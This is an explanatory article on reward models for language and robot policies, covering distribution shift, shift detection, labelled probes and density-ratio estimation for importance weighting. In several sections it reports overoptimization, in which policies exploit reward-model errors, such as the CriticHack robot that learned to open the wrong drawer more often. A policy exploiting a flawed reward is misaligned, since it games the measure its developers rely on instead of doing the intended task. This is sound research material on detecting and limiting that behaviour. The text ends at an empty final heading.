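# Importance weighting and domain adaptation for reward models

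## Reward models and the gap between labelled data and use

A reward model is a learned function that scores a state, a trajectory (the run of states and actions in one attempt at a task) or a written response in place of a human judge. Engineers build one when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour but people can recognize it, as with a helpful answer or a properly opened drawer. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit the model to them, and use it to score far more behaviour than a person could review. The system that learns from those scores is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each action or response in each situation.

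For language models, the usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps. People judge samples of the starting model's output, supervised learning fits a reward model to imitate their judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards output that the reward model scores highly. Robot learning uses much the same procedure, with camera images in place of text. The difficulty is that the labels are collected under one set of conditions, the source, and the reward model is used under another, the target.

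### Preference models and success detectors

Judges often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to score each one. A pairwise preference model learns from these choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model (1952), in which the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

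P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give 0.5. Training looks for parameters that make the recorded choices probable, which means minimizing, on average over the labelled pairs,

loss = −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

If a reward model gives 1.5 to the summary the judge preferred and 0.5 to the one the judge rejected, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge had chosen the other summary, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss has size 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The larger the slope, the more the pair changes the scores in training. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 4, the slope is only 0.02.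 Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the loss depends only on their difference. The scores of two preference models are therefore not comparable until someone sets a common zero.

When a task has a clear end state, a yes or no is the more natural label. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treat a success detector, a model that outputs whether a task was completed, as a binary reward function. They cut each recorded attempt into eight-frame clips and asked, for each clip, whether the robot or person had completed the named task. They then fine-tuned Flamingo, a model that takes in images and text and produces text, to match human raters' answers.

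Other detectors are much smaller. The robot assembly experiments in *PAKT* (2026) use a separate classifier for each task, because successfully inserting a peg looks nothing like successfully inserting a memory module. The classifier produces a raw score f from the camera image, and the robot receives reward 1 if σ(f) exceeds 0.85 (f above 1.73) and 0 otherwise. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a general-purpose robot reward model of the same name, uses a success probability of 0.6 as its threshold and ends the attempt once that is crossed. If the threshold is too low, the robot is rewarded for failures that resemble successes, and if it is too high, some real successes go unrewarded. The best threshold depends partly on how often the policy succeeds, so it can need correction as the policy improves.

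### How a policy learns from the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the policy to increase its expected score, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. To compute this divergence, take the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, and average it over responses drawn from the new policy.

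The policy that maximizes this penalized score has a closed form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments. In terms of β it reads

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β).

If two responses are equally likely before optimization and have scores of 1.5 and 0.5, then with β = 0.5 the higher-scoring response is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other afterwards. The factor is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or an error in the reward model. Optimization therefore makes overrated responses more common, so errors that hardly matter on the labelled data can matter a great deal afterwards.

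### Labels for some conditions, experience for all

In many applications, reward labels exist for only a few conditions, while unlabelled experience is plentiful. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) formalized this setting and presented what they believed to be the first practical algorithm for it with large neural networks. They credit the idea to Paul Christiano and to Dario Amodei and co-authors, who had written about it earlier that year.

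In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an agent faces a collection of environments that share one reward function. It can observe its reward in a small labelled set of these environments. In a larger unlabelled set, it can act and record what happens but cannot observe its reward. For example, a car might learn on closed courses, where someone can measure how well it drives, and then have to handle highways and city streets without that measurement. The aim is a policy that performs well across the whole collection.

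An obvious approach is to fit a reward model to the labelled environments and train on its scores in the unlabelled ones. Finn and colleagues tried this in simulation, with mixed results. On a task of steering around an obstacle, a policy trained only in the labelled environments succeeded 65% of the time across a wide range of obstacle heights, compared with 29% for the policy trained further on the fitted reward. For a two-jointed arm of varying mass, the figures were 75% and 60%. On a jumping task, the fitted reward raised the success rate from 56% to 73%.

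The paper's own algorithm uses the unlabelled experience while learning the reward. It treats the agent's runs in the labelled settings as demonstrations, then alternates between inferring a reward that makes those runs likely and improving the policy on that reward. It reached 79%, 98% and 79% on the same three tasks. On the obstacle task, a policy trained on the true reward in every setting reached only 36%, so the algorithm's advantage must come partly from rewards that are easier to learn from, and not only from their correctness.

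Finn and colleagues assumed that the labelled and unlabelled environments were drawn from the same distribution, and set aside large, systematic differences between them. This assumption often fails in later applications.

### Fixed and moving targets

Sometimes the target is a fixed new domain, such as users who write in another language or a robot in another kitchen. An unlabelled sample of the target stays representative as long as the domain doesn't change. Du and colleagues give the examples of a moved camera and extra objects in the scene, and say that adapting a detector to such changes ordinarily means collecting a new annotated dataset and retraining.

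Training the policy shifts the reward model's input distribution. At the first update, the reward model scores the kind of response that its judges saw. Every later update changes the responses, even though the users, the task and the judges stay the same. Casper and colleagues observe that the reward model will typically be inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The usual remedy is to collect fresh preference labels after some number of training iterations. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the scores mean little.

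Ackermann and colleagues formalize this argument by comparing two sets of reward-model parameters, the best possible on pairs from the starting policy and the best possible on pairs from the current policy. By definition, the first set can do no better on current pairs than the second, and in general the two are equally good only at the first update. More labels from the starting policy would not close this gap, because the argument already assumes an unlimited supply of them. The argument does depend on the reward model being misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If some setting did, the same parameters would be best under both policies, and with enough labels there would be nothing to correct. Misspecification seems the safer assumption because human judgement is so complicated.

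*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes between training and deployment from changes during ongoing interaction. It does not automatically count ordinary policy updates as a shift in either the environment or the way the policy is implemented. This hardly matters for a reward model, because its inputs change either way. It matters more that the ranking of methods varied with the component that had changed, both in the benchmarks the paper reviewed and in its own small experiments. A reward model that works with a new camera may therefore still fail with a better policy.

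When the policy is a language model, its developers can compute the probability that the old and new versions each give to any response. The probabilities of scenes in a new kitchen aren't known, so developers have to estimate from samples how much more common a given scene has become.

### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring it requires knowing true quality at many points during training, which is expensive if people must supply the judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a method that most later experiments have borrowed. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold reward model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.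 They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted well:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

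The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the peak's distance and its height. The best-of-n curve was proposed from data up to n = 1,000 and held when tested at n up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the loss, which call for different remedies. The first is noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, selecting high scores also selects errors that inflate the score, even when the inputs don't change. The second is leaving the training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it past the point where it helps. They attribute the eventual fall of the gold score mainly to this second cause. Only this cause involves a difference between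 the source and target distributions, so even a perfect correction for shift would leave the noise in place.

The 2022 experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but the method is still in use. Aouad and colleagues repeated them with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact shape is not settled, but growth in proportion to M or to its square root fits far worse. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would make it only about 25% larger. All these comparisons came from the starting policy, and the accompanying theory assumes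 that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of their quality. The result therefore applies to collecting more labels from the starting policy, and leaves open how much a few labels from the policy after it has shifted would help.

As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, a gold model cannot show errors that arise because human labels differ from what people really want. Overoptimization also does not always appear as a falling score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success without increasing wrong-drawer openings. Robometer gave most failed attempts low scores but gave wrong-drawer attempts much higher ones, so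 optimization moved the policy towards opening the wrong drawer as well as the right one, as expected from the exponential formula.

### What can change, and what one can do about it

Write x for what the reward model sees and y for the correct label. The source and target can differ in several ways:

- Covariate shift: the inputs x change in frequency while the correct label for each input stays the same.
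- Label shift: the share of each label y changes while the look of the examples within each label stays the same, as when a robot succeeds more often but its successes look as they always did.
- Changed judgements: the correct label for the same input is different in the target, as when readers in another country prefer a more formal answer.

Scoring a changing policy with a preference model closely fits the definition of covariate shift. Ackermann and colleagues write the probability of a labelled pair under the current policy as a ratio to its probability under the starting policy. The judge's probability of preferring one response to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the ratio of the policies' probabilities. If the judgements themselves have changed, these terms do not cancel, and the old labels alone cannot reveal the new preferences.

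Three families of methods address the other cases with few or no new labels. Importance weighting multiplies each labelled example's loss by its density ratio, which is how many times more likely the input is under the target distribution than under the source. Training then concentrates on the source examples that most resemble the target. A second family trains the reward model on domain-invariant features, internal representations whose distribution is the same for source and target inputs. The third widens the training data through augmentation or domain randomization, varying backgrounds, lighting or wording at random so that the model learns to ignore them.

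None of these methods adds a human judgement about the target, and each can make the reward model worse. With importance weighting, for example, a handful of comparisons out of ten thousand may carry nearly all the weight. The reward model has then in effect trained on that handful, and another sample of labels could have produced a quite different model. Ackermann and colleagues flatten their weights to reduce this variance, which adds some bias. The adapted reward model is better than the one it replaces only if the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance, which depends on the size of the shift and the number of labels.

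## Checking for shift and choosing a remedy

Each of these methods can make a reward model worse, so engineers should find out what has changed before they pick one. The easiest check is to write a description of the target. They can then run a test that needs only unlabelled inputs, collect about a hundred new labels, and monitor two quantities while the policy trains.

### Describing the target

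A useful description of the target includes the prompts or tasks, the users or scenes, and the policy whose output the reward model will score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in reinforcement learning on a language model, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to prompts in its training set. The description should also say whether the target changes over time. A new kitchen may stay the same for months, but a policy in training changes with every update, so a check on its output holds only for the training step at which it was run.

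Wibowo and colleagues list five things that can change in an environment: where an attempt starts, how the sensors register the situation, how hardware and software carry out the policy, how the environment responds, and how reward arises. Checking each one can reveal changes that are not visible in the data. In their example, 70% of an agent's attempts begin on the left at first, and the camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% begin there, and the camera image is mirrored. "Left" images still make up 70% of the data, but they now come from attempts that begin on the right. If the task were to end up on the left, the correct score for each image would have flipped, and no statistic computed from the starting images alone would show it.

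### The classifier test

If a classifier can learn to tell labelled inputs from target inputs, the two distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of labelled inputs and target inputs, and mark the first group 0 and the second 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
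3. Train a classifier to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with 0.5, the value expected if both groups come from one distribution.

This check doesn't use the human judgements. If the groups are alike, the classifier's accuracy on n test inputs varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 test inputs that is 0.016, so chance would produce an accuracy above 0.526 about one time in twenty. The formula assumes independent examples, so all responses to one prompt, or all clips from one robot attempt, should go on the same side of the train/test split.

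The probability that the test detects a real difference is approximately

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 0.5, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. For a true accuracy of 0.55, the power is 94% with 1,000 test inputs but only 41% with 200.

*DomainSAT*, the toolbox described in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), still treats shift as detectable when accuracy is significantly above chance, which is a low bar. With 100,000 test inputs, an accuracy of 0.51 is more than six standard errors above chance, even though the two groups are almost identical. The accuracy itself matters more than its statistical significance when choosing a remedy.

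Suppose the classifier is about as good as any could be and errs equally often on both groups. At an accuracy of 0.55, 45% of the labelled inputs fall on the target's side of the boundary, and correct importance weights would give them 55% of the total weight. Reweighting would hardly change the reward model. At 0.99, only 1% of the labelled inputs fall on that side, and they would carry 99% of the weight. A set of 10,000 labelled comparisons would shrink to about a hundred that count, which makes the weights unusable for most purposes. (The classifier's output also supplies the weights themselves, by a conversion that the next section derives.)

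A score near chance does not rule out a shift. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), replacing the classifier network with a smaller one slightly lowered the test's power on retinal photographs, and a shallow four-layer network lowered it more. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with a stronger network before trusting a near-chance score. With 1% of the original training data, the test's power at 100 test images was still 0.72, against 0.14 and 0.03 for two rival tests.

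The classifier can score highly by detecting differences that don't matter to the judges. *Failing Loudly* (2018) recommends ranking the inputs by the classifier's confidence that they belong to the target, and showing the top of the list to a person. If those inputs differ only in their lighting, or in a greeting that the new policy puts at the start of every response, the old judgements probably still apply. If they show behaviour that nobody has judged before, reweighting cannot supply the missing judgements.

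The test also does little to identify the kind of shift. Under label shift as defined here, a change in class shares also changes the distribution of inputs. When a robot succeeds more often, images of success become more common, and a classifier can detect this without identifying the cause. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) describes the test as detecting covariate shift but not changed class shares, because it assumes that changed shares leave the inputs alone. That assumption is wrong under the definition used here. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, assume label shift from the outset because arbitrary changes in complex data may be impossible to detect or correct, and they monitor the existing classifier's scores. They have in mind cases such as a dengue outbreak, in which the share of infected patients rises while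 the symptoms stay the same. Before assuming label shift for a robot, someone has to use labels to establish that successes still look as they did.

### A small labelled probe

*The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022), a study of programs that analyse the structure of texts, distinguishes changes in inputs from changes in error. A large change in inputs may not increase error. If the correct labels have changed, error can rise sharply even when the change in inputs is imperceptible, and only new judgements on target inputs can reveal this.

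Neither accuracy on source data nor accuracy on a public benchmark is a good substitute. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much the policy improved, and was a much poorer guide than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studied language models that act as judges, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version did.

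To run the probe, an evaluator draws 100 pairs at random from the target, has people judge them, and counts how often the reward model agrees. The draw is random because pairs chosen for their high scores would show how bad the worst cases are but not how common they are. An accuracy p measured on n labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

Razin and colleagues give a realistic example. They treated a gold reward model's preferences as correct and trained another reward model only on pairs from an existing dataset. It ranked 76.2% of such pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs drawn from the policy about to be trained. A probe of 100 labels that found 58.7% would have a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval from about 49% to 68%. That would show that accuracy had dropped well below 76%, but would not quite rule out that the reward model was no better than chance.

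Adaptation could recover only part of the drop. Razin and colleagues trained another reward model only on the policy's own pairs, and it reached just 66.0% accuracy on them, probably because two responses from one policy tend to be close in quality. Fresh labels for every prompt therefore recovered about 7 of the 17.5 points lost. With 100 labels, a 7-point difference is only one and a half standard errors, so the same probe that detected the drop could not confirm the improvement. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the difference is about three standard errors. Testing the old and new reward models on the same pairs also helps somewhat, since only the pairs on which they differ affect the comparison.

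Disagreement among judges also limits the probe. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI. If two equally reliable judges make independent errors and agree 72.6% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would match a single judge's labels on only about 84% of pairs. To check whether judgements have changed, engineers can include some old pairs in the batch. If the new judges contradict the old labels more often than the old judges contradicted one another, the correct label for the same input has probably changed.

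For success detectors, the probe can also test for label shift, in which only the class shares change. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) uses the fact that, under label shift, the classifier recognizes each class as well as before. Its accuracy should then equal the average of its old recall for each class (the share of that class it identifies correctly), weighted by the new class shares. For example, a detector that recognizes 90% of successes and 80% of failures has an accuracy of 82% when the robot succeeds 20% of the time, and should have an accuracy of 86% when the robot succeeds 60% of the time. If a probe of 100 attempts finds 60 successes but an accuracy of only 75%, something besides the class shares has changed.

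### Signs to watch during policy training

A probe goes out of date as the policy changes, so engineers also track quantities that need no labels. One is the variance of scores across several sampled responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Multiplying every score by c multiplies this variance by c², so it can be compared between reward models only if their scores are on a common scale.

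*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the spread of rewards narrowed during training and interprets this as a loss of discrimination, but it can also mean that the responses have become equally good. A narrow spread is not a sign of error either. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the true reward had a variance of 0.256, lower than that of all five learned reward models (0.314 to 0.630). Razin and colleagues prove, however, that low variance makes policy training slow, no matter how accurate the reward model is. Across their reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data.

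A wide spread can be equally misleading, because one wrong score can produce it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) examines this problem for training algorithms that standardize scores within each group of responses, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose three good responses score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. After standardization, the best of them gets +1.22. If the group also includes a poor response that the reward model wrongly scores at 9.0, the best response gets −0.52 and the poor one gets +1.73. The variance of the scores rises from 0.03 to 11.4, and training pushes the policy away from all three good responses.

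The other quantity is the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence, so a limit learned from one run may carry over to a similar one. It does not carry over between optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Divergence can also rise harmlessly when a policy changes in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

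A sudden jump in the divergence still deserves attention. When Wang and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty, the divergence rose steeply and erratically late in training if the reward model had learned from noisy labels, but steadily if they had corrected or softened the suspect labels. A smooth curve is much less informative. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that overoptimization can set in while the divergence stays within its limit, without showing up in either the divergence curve or the reward curve.

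Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific alarm in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model with a compressed internal representation and measure how far each new response lies from the starting policy's responses in that space. They flag a response if less than 1% of the starting policy's responses would lie that far out, and track the share flagged. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers. The measure still detects unfamiliarity rather than low quality, so a policy that improved in an unfamiliar way could also trigger it.

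Where an answer key exists, engineers can measure the reward model's error directly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers that a small language model gave during a training run. The average reward understated the true share of correct answers by 0.04 to 0.06 at all 100 steps. Most tasks that call for a reward model have no answer key, so engineers can only repeat the labelled probe at intervals. A policy can get worse between probes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies lost an average of 60 points between their best and final versions on Elo, a rating scale based on pairwise wins, when the judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when it reasoned first. The experiments do not establish that shift caused the difference.

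### From findings to remedies

If the probe shows no meaningful drop in accuracy, it is usually best to leave the reward model alone, even when the classifier separates the two groups perfectly. If accuracy does drop meaningfully, the remedy depends on what has changed, and more than one row of the table can apply.

| Finding | Remedy | Assumption | Symptom when the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
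| The classifier scores above chance but well short of perfect, and new judges agree with the old labels | Reweight the labelled examples | The correct label for each input is the same, and the labelled data include every kind of target input | A handful of examples carries most of the weight, and a new sample of labels produces a very different reward model |
| The classifier is nearly perfect, but relies on cues such as background or style that do not affect quality | Learn shared features | Features common to both domains predict the judgement in the same way in each | A new classifier cannot separate the domains by these features, yet probe accuracy stays low or falls |
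| Engineers can name the irrelevant difference and imitate it | Augment or randomize the training data | The alterations leave the correct label intact, and their range covers the target | The classifier still separates altered examples from target inputs, or the reward model ignores a detail that judges care about |
| The share of successes differs, but recall within each class does not | Correct the class prior (the assumed share of each class) | Successes and failures look as they did before | Probe accuracy differs from the expected accuracy by more than sampling error |
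| Judges contradict the old labels, or the target contains behaviour that nobody has judged | Collect labels | The new judges represent the people the system serves, and the target stays close to where the labels came from | Judges contradict one another, or accuracy falls again in a probe taken after further policy updates |

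## Estimating density ratios between labelled and visited states

Reweighting requires a density ratio for every labelled example. For a language model's responses, engineers can often compute that ratio exactly. For robot states or camera images, they have to estimate it from a sample of labelled states and a sample of states that the policy visits. This is difficult because a small error in the classifier used to estimate the ratio can become a large error in a weight.

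### When the probabilities are known

For a single response to a prompt, the density ratio is

w = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the old policy),

where the old policy is the one that wrote the labelled responses. A preference label covers two responses, so Ackermann and colleagues multiply the ratios of the preferred and the rejected response to get the weight of the pair.

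A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To compute the ratio between two policies, engineers add up the log-probabilities under each, subtract the old policy's sum from the current policy's, and exponentiate. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −42.0 under the current policy and −44.0 under the old one, its ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the rejected response has log-probabilities of −51.0 and −50.5, its ratio is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The pair's weight is the product of the two ratios, e^1.5, or about 4.5.

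The ratio is defined only where the old policy could have produced the response. Language models meet this condition in principle, since they give every sequence of tokens a positive probability. However, many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step of sampling, so some responses could not have appeared in the labelled set. The ratio should therefore use probabilities computed under the old policy's sampling settings.

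The method also needs the old policy's probability for every labelled response, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation. A company that sampled the pairs from its own saved model has these probabilities, but a team that downloaded a preference dataset written by several models and some people lacks them and has to estimate the ratios.

### Turning a classifier into weights

The classifier that tests for shift can also supply the weights. Take N_source labelled inputs and N_target inputs from the policy, and train a classifier to output d(x), the probability that input x came from the policy. With p_source and p_target for the two densities, the best possible classifier gives

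d(x) = N_target·p_target(x) / (N_target·p_target(x) + N_source·p_source(x)).

Dividing d by 1 − d removes the shared denominator and leaves N_target·p_target(x) over N_source·p_source(x). Multiplying by N_source/N_target then gives the density ratio:

w(x) = d(x)/(1 − d(x)) × N_source/N_target.

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 states of a robot task: 700 far from the goal, 250 near it, and 50 at its edge, where success and failure look most alike. The trained policy spends 10% of its time far from the goal, 30% near it, and 60% at the edge. The table lists the correct classifier outputs for equal numbers of labelled and visited states.

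| States | Labelled share | Visited share | Density ratio | Correct classifier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| Near | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 0.545 |
| Edge | 5% | 60% | 12 | 0.923 |

If the classifier outputs 0.96 for edge states instead of 0.923, their weight becomes 0.96/0.04, or 24, twice what it should be. The 50 edge states then carry 75% of the total weight instead of 60%. The same error of 0.037 on a far state would raise its weight only from 0.14 to 0.19. Errors in d change the weight most when d is close to 1, and the reweighted reward model depends most on those examples.

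A neural network computes log(d/(1 − d)) just before converting it to the probability d. The log of the weight is that number plus a constant, so an error of 0.69 in it doubles or halves any weight. Adding more visited states doesn't change this. With 10,000 visited states and 1,000 labelled ones, the correct d at the edge is 0.992, and an estimate of 0.996 is enough to double the weight.

Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, show that the bias in the estimated target loss is at most the largest possible loss times the average absolute error of the weights over the source. In the example, the weights are wrong by 12 on 5% of the labelled states, an average error of 0.6, so the estimate of a loss between 0 and 1 could be biased by as much as 0.6. More labels would not reduce this bias.

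Computing weights for the same labelled states that trained the classifier is an avoidable source of error. A flexible network can memorize those states as labelled and output a d near 0 for them, making their weights too small. To avoid this, engineers can split the labelled data into five parts and weight each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods fit w directly, without a classifier. They also avoid estimating the two densities separately, which would mean dividing one uncertain estimate by another that is often very small.

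Moment matching chooses weights that make averages over the labelled data equal averages over the target. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) warns that matching a finite number of averages need not recover the true ratio, even with unlimited data. In the robot example, if far, near and edge states are coded as 0, 1 and 2, the target average is 1.5. Weights of 0.36, 0 and 15 average 1 over the labelled states and reproduce that 1.5, yet they give every near state zero weight. Kernel mean matching addresses this by comparing the two distributions through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to matching all moments at once.

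The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) minimizes the KL divergence from the target distribution to the reweighted source. It does this by maximizing the average of log w over target inputs while keeping the average of w over source inputs at 1. The constraint is needed because raising every weight would otherwise increase the objective without limit.

Least-squares importance fitting minimizes the squared difference between w and the true ratio, averaged over the source. The true ratio is unknown, but it appears only in a cross term, and the source average of w times the true ratio is simply the target average of w. The objective therefore becomes

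½ × (source average of w²) − (target average of w),

which needs only the two samples. For the edge states it is 0.025w² − 0.6w, which is smallest at w = 12, as it should be. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, writes w as a sum of kernels and drops the requirement that weights be non-negative while fitting. The solution then comes from one set of linear equations, and any negative weights become zero afterwards.

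Enabe and Provasi train a neural network on the least-squares objective and add constraints that a true density ratio must satisfy. The weights must average 1 over the source, and the weighted source averages of chosen features must equal their target averages. The training loss penalizes each squared violation and includes a multiplier for each constraint, which grows while the violation persists. The multiplier for the average-one constraint needs a small step size. Training was stable at 0.1, but at 1 or above the fitted ratio either collapsed or exploded.

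### Large and unbounded ratios

Many density ratios have no upper limit. If labelled inputs follow a normal distribution and target inputs follow the same distribution with its mean moved up by 1, the ratio grows without bound as the input increases. The most common remedy is the relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of target and source. If α is the target's share of the mixture, it equals

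w / (αw + 1 − α),

and it can never exceed 1/α. With α = ½, the three groups have relative ratios of 0.25, 1.09 and 1.85, so the largest is about 7 times the smallest instead of 84 times.

The relative ratio also reduces the effect of classifier error. With α = ½ and equal sample sizes, it is exactly twice the classifier's output, so an error that raises the output from 0.923 to 0.96 raises the ratio from 1.85 to 1.92, or 4%. However, the relative ratio introduces bias, because its weights train the reward model for a distribution other than the target. The distribution that α refers to also varies between papers. Ackermann and colleagues use α for the old policy's share and set it to 0.9, so the current policy's share is 0.1 and the weights are bounded by 10 before they are flattened.

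To recover the ordinary ratio, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work in three steps. They estimate the relative ratio, cut it off just below its upper bound, and convert it back:

w = (1 − α)r / (1 − αr), where r is the relative ratio.

The cutoff is necessary because converting relative ratios to weights brings the sensitivity back. A relative ratio of 1.92 converts to a weight of 24, and one of 2 converts to infinity. If the engineers allow no weight above 20, they cap the relative ratio at 1.905. Liu and colleagues let the maximum depend on the number of unlabelled inputs, to balance the error from capping against the error from estimation.

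Regression with these weights provably learns at close to the best possible rate, even when the true ratio is unbounded. The proof requires the ratio to have a finite moment of order greater than two, which rules out the most extreme cases, and the number of unlabelled samples must grow as a power of the number of labels. The second requirement is easier to meet than most because unlabelled behaviour usually takes little effort to collect. The theorems cover regression with a squared loss and kernel methods. They don't cover preference models based on large neural networks, although the estimation steps would work the same way.

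Density ratios are also hard to estimate when the distributions are far apart, because a classifier that separates the samples perfectly shows only that the ratio is very large or very small. Telescoping estimators, which Kimura and Hino credit to Rhodes and colleagues in 2020, build a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target and multiply the ratios of neighbouring ones. Saved versions of the policy from earlier in training would be natural intermediate points. A single classifier has to output 0.999999 to represent a ratio of a million, whereas six classifiers in a chain could each output 0.909 to represent a ratio of 10. The errors also multiply, so six steps that each overestimate by 10% give a total that is 77% too high.

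### States visited over whole trajectories

A robot's policy gives known probabilities for its actions, but the states it visits also depend on its environment. One could multiply the ratios of action probabilities along a trajectory, as with tokens, but a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a product of almost 14,000.

The DICE family of methods (short for distribution correction estimation) estimates how often the new policy visits each state, relative to the recorded data, without running the new policy. It relies on a balance equation. The share of time that a policy spends in a state must equal the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from other states. With a discount factor γ, which gives step t a weight proportional to γ^t, the equation is

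visits(s) = (1 − γ) × starts(s) + γ × arrivals(s).

The method then replaces each visit share with w times the share in the recorded data and solves for w. Suppose 80% of recorded states are far from the goal and 20% are at the edge. Every attempt starts far away, and at each step the new policy has a 50% chance of moving to the edge, where it stays. The recorded transitions, together with the new policy's action probabilities, supply that 50%. With γ = 0.9, the equation for far states is

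0.8w = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8w,

so w is about 0.23. The policy spends 18% of its discounted time far from the goal and 82% at the edge, where w is therefore about 4.1. With images there are far too many states to solve for one at a time, so these methods typically train a second network alongside the weights to find where the balance equation fails.

Reward-model engineers often don't need DICE methods, because they can run the policy, collect the states it visits and train a classifier to distinguish them from the labelled states. DICE methods are more useful when running the new policy would be dangerous or expensive. They require recorded transitions (a state, the action taken and the next state), so a set of isolated labelled clips is not enough.

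### Checking the weights

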